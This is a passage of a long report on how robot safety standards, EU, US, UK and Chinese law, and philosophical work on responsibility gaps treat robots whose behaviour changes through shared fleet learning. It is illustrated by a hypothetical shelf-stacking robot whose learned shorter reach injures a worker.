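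According to ISO's *Robotics*, the planned standard ISO 25785-1 covers industrial robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. It applies to robots with any number of legs, wheels or arms. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the project, and a committee draft went out to experts for comment around June 2026. Franklin expects publication in about May 2028, which she calls fast for a standard. A separate second part will cover installing the robots.

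The scope depends on how a robot balances, not on how it learns. Learning still matters, because an update that changes how a humanoid walks could also change how it falls, and none of the stop categories for machines is clearly safe when a robot might fall on someone. ZDNet Korea also mentions a new ISO working group on datasets for humanoids, and Franklin expects it to discuss data requirements for humanoid safety. If the group required developers to record which robot and site each run came from, investigators would find it much easier to trace a behaviour like the shorter reach.

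### AI in and around safety functions

Other documents cover AI and safety functions in any industry. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469, covers three cases, which are AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The shelf robot with a simple monitor is an example of the second. The report gives guidance rather than requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out.

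TR 5469 also classifies AI by how much it can affect a safety function. In one class, the AI isn't part of the safety function but can influence it indirectly. In another, engineers have separated the two well enough that the AI can't affect the safety function. Being unable to change the monitor's code isn't enough to put Robot B's policy in the second class, because the policy can still determine how often the monitor has to act, and some safety functions depend on not acting too often.

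In category 2, a common design under ISO 13849-1, the system tests itself at intervals. These tests must normally happen at least 100 times as often as the safety function has to act. In the earlier illustration, the old policy sent the arm toward the gap once in 100 hours, so one test an hour would be enough. If an updated policy did so 60 times an hour, the monitor would need 6,000 tests an hour, unless it could test itself each time it acted and still stop the arm in time. The calculation behind the monitor's performance level would no longer be valid, even though its hardware and code were unchanged.

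The planned ISO/IEC TS 22440 series would turn much of this guidance into requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 covers the same three uses of AI, and engineers would apply it together with a functional safety standard such as IEC 61508. The proposal BSI published calls for specific details on machine learning and general considerations on security. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

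Car manufacturers have more detailed documents. ISO 21448 deals with vehicles that cause harm although nothing has broken, for instance because a camera can't distinguish a pale lorry from the sky. The shelf accident is similar. The 2022 edition added a clause on what happens once customers are using the function (ISO, 2022, foreword). ISO/PAS 8800, a provisional specification published in 2024, extends this work to AI in road vehicles, from the choice of training data to monitoring in use. UL 4600 also requires monitoring after release.

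These documents don't cover warehouse robots, but a committee writing robot safety standards could borrow from them. The most useful rule for a learning fleet would require someone to keep checking, after the robots start work, that the assumptions behind the original approval still hold.

### China's standards for humanoids

China has been more willing than ISO to cover training in robot standards. At the end of February 2026, a technical committee under its industry ministry presented a national system of standards for humanoids and other AI-controlled robots, developed with more than 120 research institutions, companies and industrial users. One of its six parts covers the robots' computing, including the full life cycle of their data and how developers train and deploy models, according to China Media Group. Other parts cover components, complete machines, applications, and safety and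 ethics.

The programme's structure doesn't show how strict the individual standards will be. A standard for deploying models could require a release review for every update or only specify a file format.

In December 2026, the ministry proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoids and allowed 18 months to develop each, according to News.ru. If the work keeps to schedule, the standards should be ready in mid-2028, about the same time as ISO 25785-1. The public could comment on the plan from 3 to 9 December.

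One of the nine is about ethics. Most of the coverage focused on its limits on emotional dependence, but Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that it would also define the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers and operators and give each robot a unique identifier that nobody can alter. The identifier would help investigators connect a training run to a particular robot. But the proposal could also hinder them by requiring companies to delete data within set periods and erase everything on a robot before scrapping it. If a company deleted the recording of Robot A's run before Robot B hurt anyone, investigators could identify Robot A but would have no recording to examine.

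Chinese manufacturers are building humanoid robots before the rules are in place. Global Times reports that they built more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, and a ministry official expected them to build over 100,000 in the full year.

### Do the standards cover machine-to-machine learning?

ISO's technical report *Safety of machinery* (ISO/TR 22100-5, 2021) describes machine-to-machine learning. It discusses a laser cutter that uses 180 pins and more than 2,500 suction cups to remove finished parts from a metal sheet. If a part gets stuck, the machine tries again in a different way. When an attempt succeeds after an earlier failure, a central system analyses the data and can send the result to every other machine of the same type.

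According to the report, this learning creates no new hazard because guards keep people away from the cutting table, so the designer doesn't need to add protection. For this machine, the engineer's reply is convincing. Even if the cutters exchanged thousands of lessons that no person had reviewed, a person outside the guard would be as safe as before. The guard also costs much less than reviewing every lesson.

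The report's other main example, a driverless vehicle that learns to choose its own route and speed among people in a factory, is less reassuring. According to the report, learning can add risks here, including higher speeds, sudden turns and "movement in areas without sufficient clearance". The last risk closely matches the shelf accident. The designer should set boundaries in advance, detect people with sensors and limit the vehicle's energy so that contact doesn't injure anyone.

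Learning can also affect whether such limits keep working. The report notes that brake wear on an AI-guided vehicle is only partly predictable. In the earlier calculation, the shelf robot's arm needed about 38 centimetres to stop. If a new policy braked harder and more often, wearing the brakes until they slowed the arm by only 4 metres per second squared, the arm would need 43 centimetres. A monitor set for the original distance would let the arm travel about five centimetres too far. Regular brake tests would reveal the wear, but the maintenance schedule may date from before the update.

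The report concludes that the risks of AI "can be completely addressed" by the method in ISO 12100, provided that the machine stays within the manufacturer's limits. But it excludes machines designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects, and it doesn't cover AI inside safety functions, so it leaves out the machines for which its conclusion would be most doubtful. It is also only six pages of guidance, written before robots controlled by large neural networks were common.

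The next edition of ISO 12100 will probably mention learned behaviour directly. Intertek's *Bringing Safety Thinking into the Digital Age* (2025) notes that the 2010 edition didn't have to deal with AI or remote software updates. The draft's foreword, which Certifico reproduces, lists a new reference to "self-evolving behaviour" of AI, a phrase also found in EU machinery law. The reference is one item in a list in the part on risk assessment. It should make designers consider learning, but the foreword doesn't suggest that they will have to repeat the assessment each time a machine learns something. Public comments on a draft closed on 14 September 2026, according to DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026).

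The engineer is right that a physical limit works regardless of how a robot learned to move. Operator B's worker would probably have been safe if the integrator had applied the existing standards to everything the arm could do. But integrators also make judgements based on what they see a robot do. If Robot B had swung wide throughout commissioning, an integrator might reasonably have decided that the gap needed only a warning sign. A later update could make that judgement wrong without anyone at the warehouse knowing.

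The standards could address this by requiring manufacturers to list the assumptions about a robot's movements that each installation depends on, such as "the arm doesn't enter openings", and to check every update against the list. If an update broke that assumption, operator B would have to receive a warning and a new assessment before Robot B used the new weights. This would be less work than repeating the whole assessment every week, and it wouldn't affect the laser cutter, because its guard doesn't depend on how it moves.

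Physical limits do much less to make service robots safe, because they can't prevent dangers like the hot pan. ISO 13482's clause on autonomous decisions covers such dangers in principle, but it will protect people from learned behaviour only if someone reapplies it after the behaviour changes.

| Standard | Machines covered | Status in late 2026 | Behaviour changed after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
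| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Industrial robots, away from the public | Published 2025; EU listing in September 2026 | Limits motion whatever its origin; Part 1 has no heading on learning or software updates |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | 2014 edition; replacement at final draft by June | Clause on autonomous decisions, whatever their origin |
| UL 3300 | Robots that serve, inform, teach or entertain | Published | UL 5500 separately covers remote updates that affect safety |
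| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | 2023 edition | Detection of people and assessed driving areas limit new routes |
| R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots, United States | Parts 1 and 2 published | Relies on risk assessment by the manufacturer and the installer |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Committee draft; expected 2028 | Not mentioned in the public scope |
| ISO/TR 22100-5 | Machines that use machine learning within set limits | Published 2021; guidance only | Describes learning shared between machines and relies on guards or set boundaries |
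| ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440 | AI in or around safety functions | TR published 2024; TS in draft | Conventional safety functions can contain AI-controlled equipment |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published 2024 | Includes monitoring in use |
| Chinese humanoid standards | Humanoids and other AI-controlled robots | System presented in February; nine mandatory standards proposed in December | Plans cover training and deployment of models |

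## What the law requires of machines that change after sale

A robot maker can often choose whether to follow a standard, but it must obey the law wherever it sells. Safety law for machines focuses on the moment of sale. The maker checks the machine, declares it safe and sells it, and the authorities usually step in later only if something goes wrong. By the time Robot B broke a worker's fingers, it no longer moved as it had when operator B bought it. The EU has the most specific rules on machines that change after sale, so suppose that both warehouses are in the EU and bought their robots after the new rules took effect.

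### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Learning machines were one reason for the change. The law firm Taylor Wessing's marked-up copy (2022) of the original proposal lists the concerns that software updates can alter a machine's behaviour after sale and that manufacturers may be unable to assess all the risks of machine learning beforehand.

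Under the Regulation, the manufacturer assesses the machine's risks and designs it to meet the safety requirements in Annex III. The manufacturer then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the machine and keeps the technical documents for at least ten years. If the manufacturer later has reason to believe that the machine doesn't comply, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the machine, and tell the national authorities if anyone is at risk. After the shelf accident, the manufacturer would probably have to do this for every robot that had the shorter reach.

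The Regulation gives duties to manufacturers, their representatives, importers and distributors. A company that only trains a policy for someone else's robot is none of these, unless it separately sells software that performs a safety function. In the shelf example, the model supplier chose the training goal, but the manufacturer must answer to the authorities for the result. The manufacturer would need a contract to get the supplier's test results or to insist on a different goal.

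### Which learned functions need an outside assessor

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. For six categories in Part A of Annex I, they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. Four are conventional, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two concern machine learning that performs a safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the notified body assesses only the built-in system.

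The maker of a neural network that recognises hands and stops a robot's arm could have a notified body examine a specimen of the design. Under the EU's usual rules for this procedure, the body must then approve any change that may affect compliance, which would be slow for a network that changes every week. Alternatively, the body could assess and monitor the maker's whole quality system, including how the maker designs and tests the product. This would suit frequent updates better, and it resembles the UN's approach to vehicle software.

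Robot B's manufacturer could probably assess the robot without outside help, because the policy's purpose was to put boxes on shelves, not to perform a safety function. The European Union defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk.

There would be an exception if the risk assessment had treated the gap as safe because the robot always swung its arm wide. The policy would then have been carrying out a protective measure, the wide swing. A manufacturer that wants to avoid an outside assessment therefore has a reason to install a simple monitor rather than rely on learned behaviour for safety. If another company sells the monitor separately as a logic unit for safety functions, that company can assess it without a notified body, provided it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

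This incentive makes sense for machines that a simple monitor can make safe. It does little about dangers like the hot pan, because the household robot's policy still has no official safety function.

### What a machine may learn

Manufacturers also have to meet the Annex III requirements when they assess a machine themselves. Section 1.2.1 contains most of the rules about learning:

| Requirement | Machines it covers | Effect in the shelf example |
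|---|---|---|
| The control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space | Self-evolving machines designed to work with some autonomy | Forbids the shorter reach only if the defined space excludes the gap |
| The machine and its operators must not change settings or rules in ways that could create danger, including while it learns | All machines | Arguably forbids the update, if the machine "generated" the new weights |
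| It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe | Self-evolving machines designed to work with some autonomy | Calls for something like a rollback |
| A log must cover interventions and new versions of safety software, for five years after each upload | All machines | Covers changes to the monitor, but probably not to the policy |
| Software-based safety systems must record their safety-related decisions, and the data must last one year | Self-evolving machines designed to work with some autonomy | Could show whether the monitor acted, but not why the policy chose the reach |

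How much the first requirement limits learning depends on who defines the movement space and how. The shorter reach would comply if the manufacturer defined the space as everywhere the arm can reach, but it would break the rule on the first attempt if the manufacturer excluded openings where a person might put a hand. A manufacturer that wants to comply easily has an incentive to define the space broadly.

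It is also unclear whether Robot B "generated" its new weights. The model supplier's computers calculated them from many robots' runs, and Robot B only downloaded them. A court might treat the robots and those computers as one learning system, but the wording seems to fit a single machine that changes its own settings.

The logs kept for these two periods are of limited use. They cover safety software and safety decisions, so they wouldn't preserve the recording of Robot A's run or the label an employee gave it. Their only purpose is to show a national authority that the machine complies, once the authority has made a reasoned request.

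Another section of Annex III would be more useful to an investigator. It requires a machine to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely, and to collect evidence of changes to its installed software. If Robot B stored its own weights, it would have to collect evidence of the update. But if its policy ran on cloud servers, as in AgiBot's 96-robot experiment, there might be no change on the robot to record.

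Authorities can also ask for a machine's source code or programming logic when they need it to check compliance. The European Union defines source code as something written in a programming language people can understand, so a file of weights does not qualify. Authorities might still obtain the weights as "programming logic" or as other information needed to prove compliance.

The best argument that the manufacturer broke the law may concern its original risk assessment, which had to cover dangers it could foresee at the time of sale from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), the signed text of the same law, adds that the assessment should address software updates already foreseen. The manufacturer knew that training would reward speed, and an engineer could have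 predicted that faster placement might mean shorter paths. It should therefore have considered in advance what those paths might pass through.

Annex III also requires learning machines, where relevant, to communicate to their operators what they are going to do and why. For example, Robot B could have projected its next movement onto the shelf as a strip of light. Explaining why would have been harder, because its policy doesn't produce reasons.

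### Is a policy replaced every week "self-evolving"?

Several of these rules apply only to self-evolving machines, but the Regulation never defines the term. It could mean only machines that keep learning in use, or any machine whose behaviour came from training.

The testing company Intertek (2025) favours the broader meaning. It argues that a trained network behaves unpredictably whether or not its weights still change, so a network that never changes after sale counts as self-evolving. This reading fits the purpose of outside assessment, since a network that fails to recognise a glove is dangerous even if it never learns again. However, Intertek cites no official authority for the reading, and it sells the assessments that more companies would then need.

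The wording better supports the narrower meaning. The Regulation refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to the "intended evolution" of its behaviour during its life. Its preamble describes machines that "can learn to perform new actions". The Commission's original proposal covered AI systems that ensure safety functions, but the final text replaced "AI systems" with the phrase about self-evolving behaviour. Legislators could have kept the earlier wording if they had wanted to cover every trained network.

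A fixed policy that a company replaces every week falls between the two meanings. If engineers choose the data, test each version and decide whether to release it, the change resembles an ordinary software update. If a central computer trains on the robots' runs and sends out new weights without anyone approving them, as in AgiBot's *SOP* system, it is hard to deny that the behaviour evolves by itself. It shouldn't matter that the training happens outside the robots.

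Oddly, under this reading, adding a release review could take a fleet outside the rules on self-evolving machines. That might be reasonable if the review were thorough, but the Regulation doesn't set a standard for such reviews. Until a court or the Commission settles the meaning, a cautious manufacturer would treat a learning fleet as self-evolving. For Robot B, this would mean limits on its movement space and a way to correct it, but still no outside assessment.

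### When an update counts as a substantial modification

A substantial modification is a change after sale that requires a new assessment, and anyone who makes one takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021) explains that the rule is needed because owners commonly modify machines to add a function or improve performance, and a machine modified without the manufacturer's agreement may no longer be safe. The rule was designed for a factory that rebuilds its press, and it fits poorly when a manufacturer changes thousands of robots every week.

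A physical or digital change is substantial only if it meets three conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
3. It requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The manufacturer in the shelf example planned to update the policy, but nobody planned the shorter reach. If planning the update is enough, a manufacturer could escape the rule by announcing at the time of sale that the robot will improve. If the manufacturer must have foreseen the particular behaviour, almost any surprising result of training could meet the first condition. It is probably better to count an update as planned only if the risk assessment considered the kind of change it made. Otherwise, the duty to assess foreseen updates would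 have little purpose.

The third condition is stranger, because whether an update is substantial can depend on how the hazard is fixed, even when the reach and the injury are identical. If operator B can make the shelf safe by screwing a panel over the gap, nobody has to change the safety control system, so the update isn't substantial, but if the only solution is a sensor that stops the arm, the update may well be substantial.

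If the manufacturer sold only an arm and an integrator built it into a complete shelf-stacking machine, the integrator is the legal manufacturer of that machine. The arm maker's weekly updates then come from a different company, and the integrator may not have planned for them. An update that also met the other two conditions could make the arm maker responsible for assessing the whole machine, including parts it has never seen, such as the shelves.

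Operator B could also download a skill from an unrelated developer. The robot's manufacturer would probably not have foreseen that skill, unless it ran the online store. If the skill also met the other conditions, the company that carried out the modification would become the manufacturer. This could well be operator B, since it chose and installed the skill, although it would know much less about it than the developer. Operator B would then have to assess the risks, prepare technical documents and declare that the robot complied, which a warehouse manager installing a skill is unlikely to expect.

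A family that installs a new cooking skill on its own robot is exempt from the manufacturer's duties. It would be unreasonable to require a conformity assessment from a family, but the exemption may mean that nobody has to assess the modified robot. The rule is stricter for a distributor that adds the skill before selling the robot, because the distributor counts as the manufacturer if the change might affect compliance.

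A 2009 EU directive separately requires employers to have work equipment inspected after events that could make it unsafe, such as modifications or accidents. Operator B might have found the shorter reach in such an inspection, but only if someone had told it about the update. The Machinery Regulation describes instructions for use as information that comes with the machine when it goes on sale or into service. It has no obvious equivalent of the UN rule that carmakers must tell users what an update changes.

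### Supervising mobile robots

The Regulation has extra rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless truck that moves pallets. The machinery must either work in an enclosed, protected area or detect people and obstacles nearby, and some machines may need both. Where a supervisory function is relevant, it must show a remote supervisor completely and accurately what the machine is doing and alert them to danger. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active.

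The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only while they can see the area, directly or through cameras. The machine must perform its safety functions without relying on the supervisor, because the supervisor's commands may arrive too late. The European Union doesn't set a maximum number of machines per supervisor, so one person could be responsible for 50 robots.

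The limit on commands could affect how fleets learn. In systems such as Sirius-Fleet, remote workers take control of a robot to correct its movements, and the corrections become training data. Taking over an arm to finish a task goes beyond starting the robot, stopping it or moving it to safety. To do this with a mobile robot in the EU, a company would probably have to provide a separate remote control that meets the rules for remotely controlled machines.

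None of these mobility rules would apply if Robots A and B were arms bolted to the floor. Robotaxis are outside the Regulation because EU vehicle law covers them. Humanoids that walk around a warehouse should fall within the Regulation, although its rules on braking and steering were evidently written for wheeled machines.

### How the AI Act's duties moved

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must let people oversee such a system, make it log events automatically and monitor it after sale. If it keeps learning, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become the input for its later operation. In the shelf example, the shorter reach could reinforce itself in a similar way.

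These duties will no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744, moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I when it took effect on 27 July 2026. Only the Act's test for what is high-risk and a few provisions on testing and amendments apply to products in Section B.

Article 3 of the new law is meant to bring the duties back through machinery law. It makes three changes to the Machinery Regulation:

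- The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III by delegated act, a law that it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, logs, quality management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028.
- Until the EU has machinery standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.
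- Parliament and the Council can revoke the Commission's power or block a delegated act.

Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by another two. To be safe, the Commission would therefore need to adopt the act by about the beginning of April 2028. In the meantime, a robot maker faces these rules:

| Period | Main rules for a new industrial robot |
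|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The 2006 Machinery Directive, which has no specific rules on self-evolving behaviour |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions |
| By 2 August 2028 | The Machinery Regulation and the new requirements for high-risk AI |

The same law postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for products to 2 August 2028. If the delegated act arrives on time, moving machinery to Section B leaves no additional gap. If it is late, neither set of duties will apply to robots, although the existing rules in Annex III still will.

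### The arguments for and against the change

Manufacturers complained mainly about duplication. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains that the maker of a vision system that detects people might have needed one assessment under the AI Act and another for the complete machine. Trade associations such as Germany's VDMA campaigned for a single set of rules. About 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, according to the Machinery Regulation's preamble, so a second set of documents could be a serious expense. The standards that companies needed in order to comply with the AI Act were also late.

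The change also has a good safety argument behind it. A danger such as a crushed hand depends on the robot's arm, its speed and its surroundings as much as on the network, and an assessor who understands machines can consider these together.

The European Trade Union Confederation has criticised the EU's digital simplification as deregulation. On machinery, the strongest concern is that Parliament and the Council gave up duties they had already agreed in exchange for rules the Commission hasn't written. EUROGIP accepts that the stated aim is to reorganise the duties, but cautions that their effect will depend on the delegated act and how far it adapts them to machinery. The instruction to "reflect" the AI Act would allow much weaker duties.

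Workers could also lose the protections in Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace, and to assign competent people to oversee it. The delegated act doesn't have to reflect that article. The loss would be only partial, because older EU law still requires employers to consult workers when they introduce new technology. But consultation about a robot's introduction might not cover its later updates.

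The change would have made little difference to the worker at operator B. Under the amended AI Act, a safety component includes AI whose malfunction would endanger health and safety, which could include a policy controlling a heavy arm. But AI in a product is high-risk only if the product also needs an outside assessment, which machinery law requires mainly for learned safety functions. Robot B's policy would therefore probably have fallen outside both the AI Act's original duties and their replacement.

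If Robot B also had a learned hand detector, the robot would need an outside assessment, and one could argue that its policy would then be high-risk too. A good argument against that reading is that the Machinery Regulation limits the outside assessment to the hand detector. The Commission could settle the question when it writes the delegated act.

### Changes planned in advance

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment. But a change to a system that keeps learning doesn't count as substantial if the developer had already determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documents. The description must cover the effect on performance and explain how the system will continue to comply.

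For example, the maker of a robot that helps patients walk again might plan to retrain it every month on data from several hospitals. The maker could state that training may adjust the timing of the support but never raise the force above a fixed limit. A new version within those bounds wouldn't need another assessment, but one that exceeded the force limit probably would. This resembles the FDA's change plans for medical devices.

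The AI Act is stricter about planning than the Machinery Regulation, because it requires the developer to have written the change down before the first assessment ended. A general intention to improve the product isn't enough. This rule is in a part of the Act that the Commission doesn't have to copy into machinery law. But the Commission must reflect the Act's requirements on technical documents, and could use them to make robot makers describe their planned changes.

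The Act's high-risk duties still reach some robots:

- medical robots that need an outside assessment, such as many surgical robots
- some robots in other Section A categories, such as toys and equipment for explosive atmospheres, if the AI is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment
- robots used for certain sensitive purposes, such as monitoring and evaluating workers' performance, whatever product law covers them

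The duties apply to sensitive uses from 2 December 2027 and to the product categories from 2 August 2028. A medical robot model already on the market by then can stay on sale without meeting them until its design changes significantly. The European Union doesn't explain whether retraining the robot's control policy changes its design. If retraining doesn't, an old robot model could learn new behaviour for years without meeting the duties.

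The Machinery Regulation doesn't cover every household robot, because it excludes household appliances that fall under EU law on electrical or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is clearly an appliance, but it is less clear whether a humanoid that cooks, cleans and carries toys upstairs is one. If it is, the regulation's limits on self-evolving machines don't apply to it. Under the EU's general law on consumer products, which fills gaps in more specific laws, companies must consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" when they assess its safety. This requirement could cover the hot pan, but the law doesn't require an outside assessor.

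### The United States

American law has no general equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers rather than the companies that make their machines. It has no standard specifically for robots, but its general rule on guarding machines would cover a moving arm that can crush a hand. Employers must also keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

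Operator B could have broken the guarding rule by leaving the gap open, whatever the robot had learned. It would have a better defence against the broader duty, because nobody had recognised the new hazard. The manufacturer sent the update but generally has no duty to OSHA for workers at a customer's warehouse. OSHA might not hear of the accident, because employers must report deaths, amputations, the loss of an eye and hospital admissions, but two broken fingers treated in an afternoon would normally appear only in the employer's own records.

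Companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours if they learn of a defect in a household robot that could create a substantial hazard. If a robot's policy repeatedly caused it to leave hot pans near children, the manufacturer would probably have to report it. The Commission doesn't approve most products or their updates in advance. Vehicle law also relies on manufacturers to certify their own products and report defects, as the robotaxi recalls illustrate.

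State laws on AI have mostly dealt with other risks. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The policies that control today's robots are far too small to qualify. In 2025, California's legislature also passed a "No Robo Bosses" bill, but the governor vetoed it. It concerned software that disciplines or dismisses workers and would not have covered injuries caused by robots. Neither measure would have required anyone to test Robot B's update.

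### China

China's planned mandatory standards for humanoids would have more legal force than the ISO standards do by themselves, because its Standardization Law forbids companies to make, sell or import products that don't meet a mandatory standard. If one of the planned standards required a release review, a manufacturer that skipped it would be breaking the law. Until the standards exist, general laws on product quality and workplace safety cover the robots.

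China already supervises updates to cars more closely. In February 2025, its industry ministry and market regulator told carmakers to test updates thoroughly and file them with the authorities before sending them to customers. A similar rule for robots would give the authorities a record of each release. That record might not reveal the shorter reach, since it would contain only what the manufacturer had found and chosen to describe.

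### The United Kingdom

Machinery law in Great Britain still follows the EU's 2006 directive, so it has no category for self-evolving machines. Northern Ireland follows the EU's product rules and will apply the new Regulation. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers update British product law, including for software, but manufacturers have no new duties until ministers use that power.

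Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is useful here despite its age. It requires companies that design, make or supply equipment for work to ensure that the equipment is safe, as far as is reasonably practicable, and to send customers revised information when they learn of a serious risk. Once the manufacturer knew about the shorter reach, it would have had to warn operator B and its other customers. Before then, its compliance would depend on whether it had done enough testing to discover the problem.

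Operator B might not tell the authorities about the first injury. British employers must report most broken bones that workers suffer in accidents at work, but the rule excludes fingers, thumbs and toes. Operator B would have to report the accident only if the worker couldn't do their normal job for more than seven days.

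## Who is morally responsible for behaviour nobody reviewed

The worker with two broken fingers will want to know whose fault the accident was, whether or not operator B has to report it. A court can sometimes order a company to pay without deciding that anyone behaved badly, but moral blame seems to require more. Most people think it unfair to blame someone for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and each of the five parties in the shelf example can offer some version of that defence.

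### The argument for a responsibility gap

The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap*, published in 2004. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person knew the relevant facts and had enough control over the machine.
2. If a machine keeps learning while in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control everything it will do.
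3. For some of the harm that such machines cause, it is therefore not fair to hold anyone responsible.

The operating manual for an ordinary machine divides responsibility between manufacturer and user by describing what to expect. Someone who burns down a house with a candle that worked normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle exploded. No manual can list what a machine will learn. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which discovers that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child. Neither the robot's maker nor the child's parents decided that it should gallop.

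Matthias thinks that statistics don't show who is responsible for a particular error, even if a manufacturer knows that 97% of its self-adjusting lifts work almost perfectly. He accepts that some accidents have always been nobody's fault and that society shares their cost, for instance through insurance. He worries that learning machines will make such cases much more common, but he doesn't think giving them up is realistic.

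### What sharing between robots adds

The robot dog in Matthias's example learned to gallop in the home where it hurt the child, so the parents might have noticed and switched it off. Robot B's reach was learned in an empty aisle of another company's warehouse, with which neither operator B nor the injured worker had any connection. Until then, robot B had always swung its arm wide, so watching it work would only have made the staff more confident. Operator B therefore has a better excuse than the parents.

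The model supplier has a weaker excuse than the robot dog's maker. A robot that learns alone can change its behaviour without anyone releasing an update. In a fleet that pools its experience, new behaviour passes through a central computer, where someone can test it before other robots receive it. The supplier couldn't have predicted the shorter reach before training, but could have found it afterwards by comparing arm paths. Matthias's second premise is much less convincing when someone could have checked the behaviour and didn't. His argument applies much better to robots that exchange weights directly, since they may have no single point where anyone could check new behaviour.

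### Answering for the decision to release

A machine's unpredictability can also be a reason to hold someone responsible for using it. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, gives the example of a person who knowingly uses dangerous equipment controlled by a randomising program. That person can't predict what the equipment will do, but is clearly responsible if it hurts someone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) similarly observe in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that people who settle an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin.

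Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He says the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without adequate warnings, but he treats this as a separate matter and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. The shelf robot's makers did have safer options, such as a monitor that kept the arm out of openings.

Blame for the release should fall mainly on whoever had the power to stop it. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour may deserve blame for what it does. They are less sure that developers, who have less say in such decisions, deserve blame. By this reasoning, the manager at the model supplier who allowed unreviewed updates would be more blameworthy than the engineer who ran the training.

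This reply doesn't close the gap completely, because a company might review an update carefully and still miss a rare fault. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that we can accept that nobody is to blame for some harm by robots, if the risk to each person is as low as technology allows. They note that we already accept this when a bridge collapses although everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves open what counts as reasonable care with learning machines, and could let engineers set their own standard.

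The disagreement doesn't affect the shelf example much, since the makers could easily have reduced the risk. It would matter if the model supplier had run thousands of trials and kept the arm out of every known opening, but the arm still hurt someone in a way nobody had imagined. Blaming the supplier then would mean blaming it for using a learning machine at all. That is fair only if the benefits, such as fewer dropped boxes, didn't justify the remaining risk to workers.

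### Robots as partners under human direction

Nyholm also questions whether robots act independently enough to create a responsibility gap. He compares them to a small child who rakes leaves because a parent asked, while the parent watches and corrects. The child does most of the work, but the two act together under the parent's direction. If an adult and a child rob a bank this way, the adult is responsible even if the child holds the gun. When a company monitors its self-driving cars and updates them to drive as it prefers, Nyholm regards the people who make and update the cars as mainly responsible.

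To find the responsible people in a particular case, he suggests asking several questions. For Robot B, the answers point to different companies:

| Question | Answer for Robot B |
|---|---|
| Who supervises it? | Operator B, if anyone was watching |
| Who can stop it? | Operator B on site; the manufacturer throughout the fleet |
| Whose preferences does its way of moving follow? | The model supplier's, through the training goal |
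| Who can best observe what it does? | Operator B |
| Who broadly understands how it works? | The model supplier |

Nyholm admits it is hard to decide who is most responsible when a machine serves both its owner and the company that updates it, and he leaves the question open. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that worries about gaps are still justified when several people are involved but have no obvious shared project. The shelf example is a clear case, because its two operators have never dealt with each other.

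Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees that people supervise today's systems but denies that they act together with them as partners. For Robot B, this distinction makes little difference, because humans are responsible on either view. The third question in the table seems the most important. The model supplier chose a goal that rewarded speed without accounting for people's hands, whereas operator B could observe the new movement only once it was dangerous.

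### Meaningful human control

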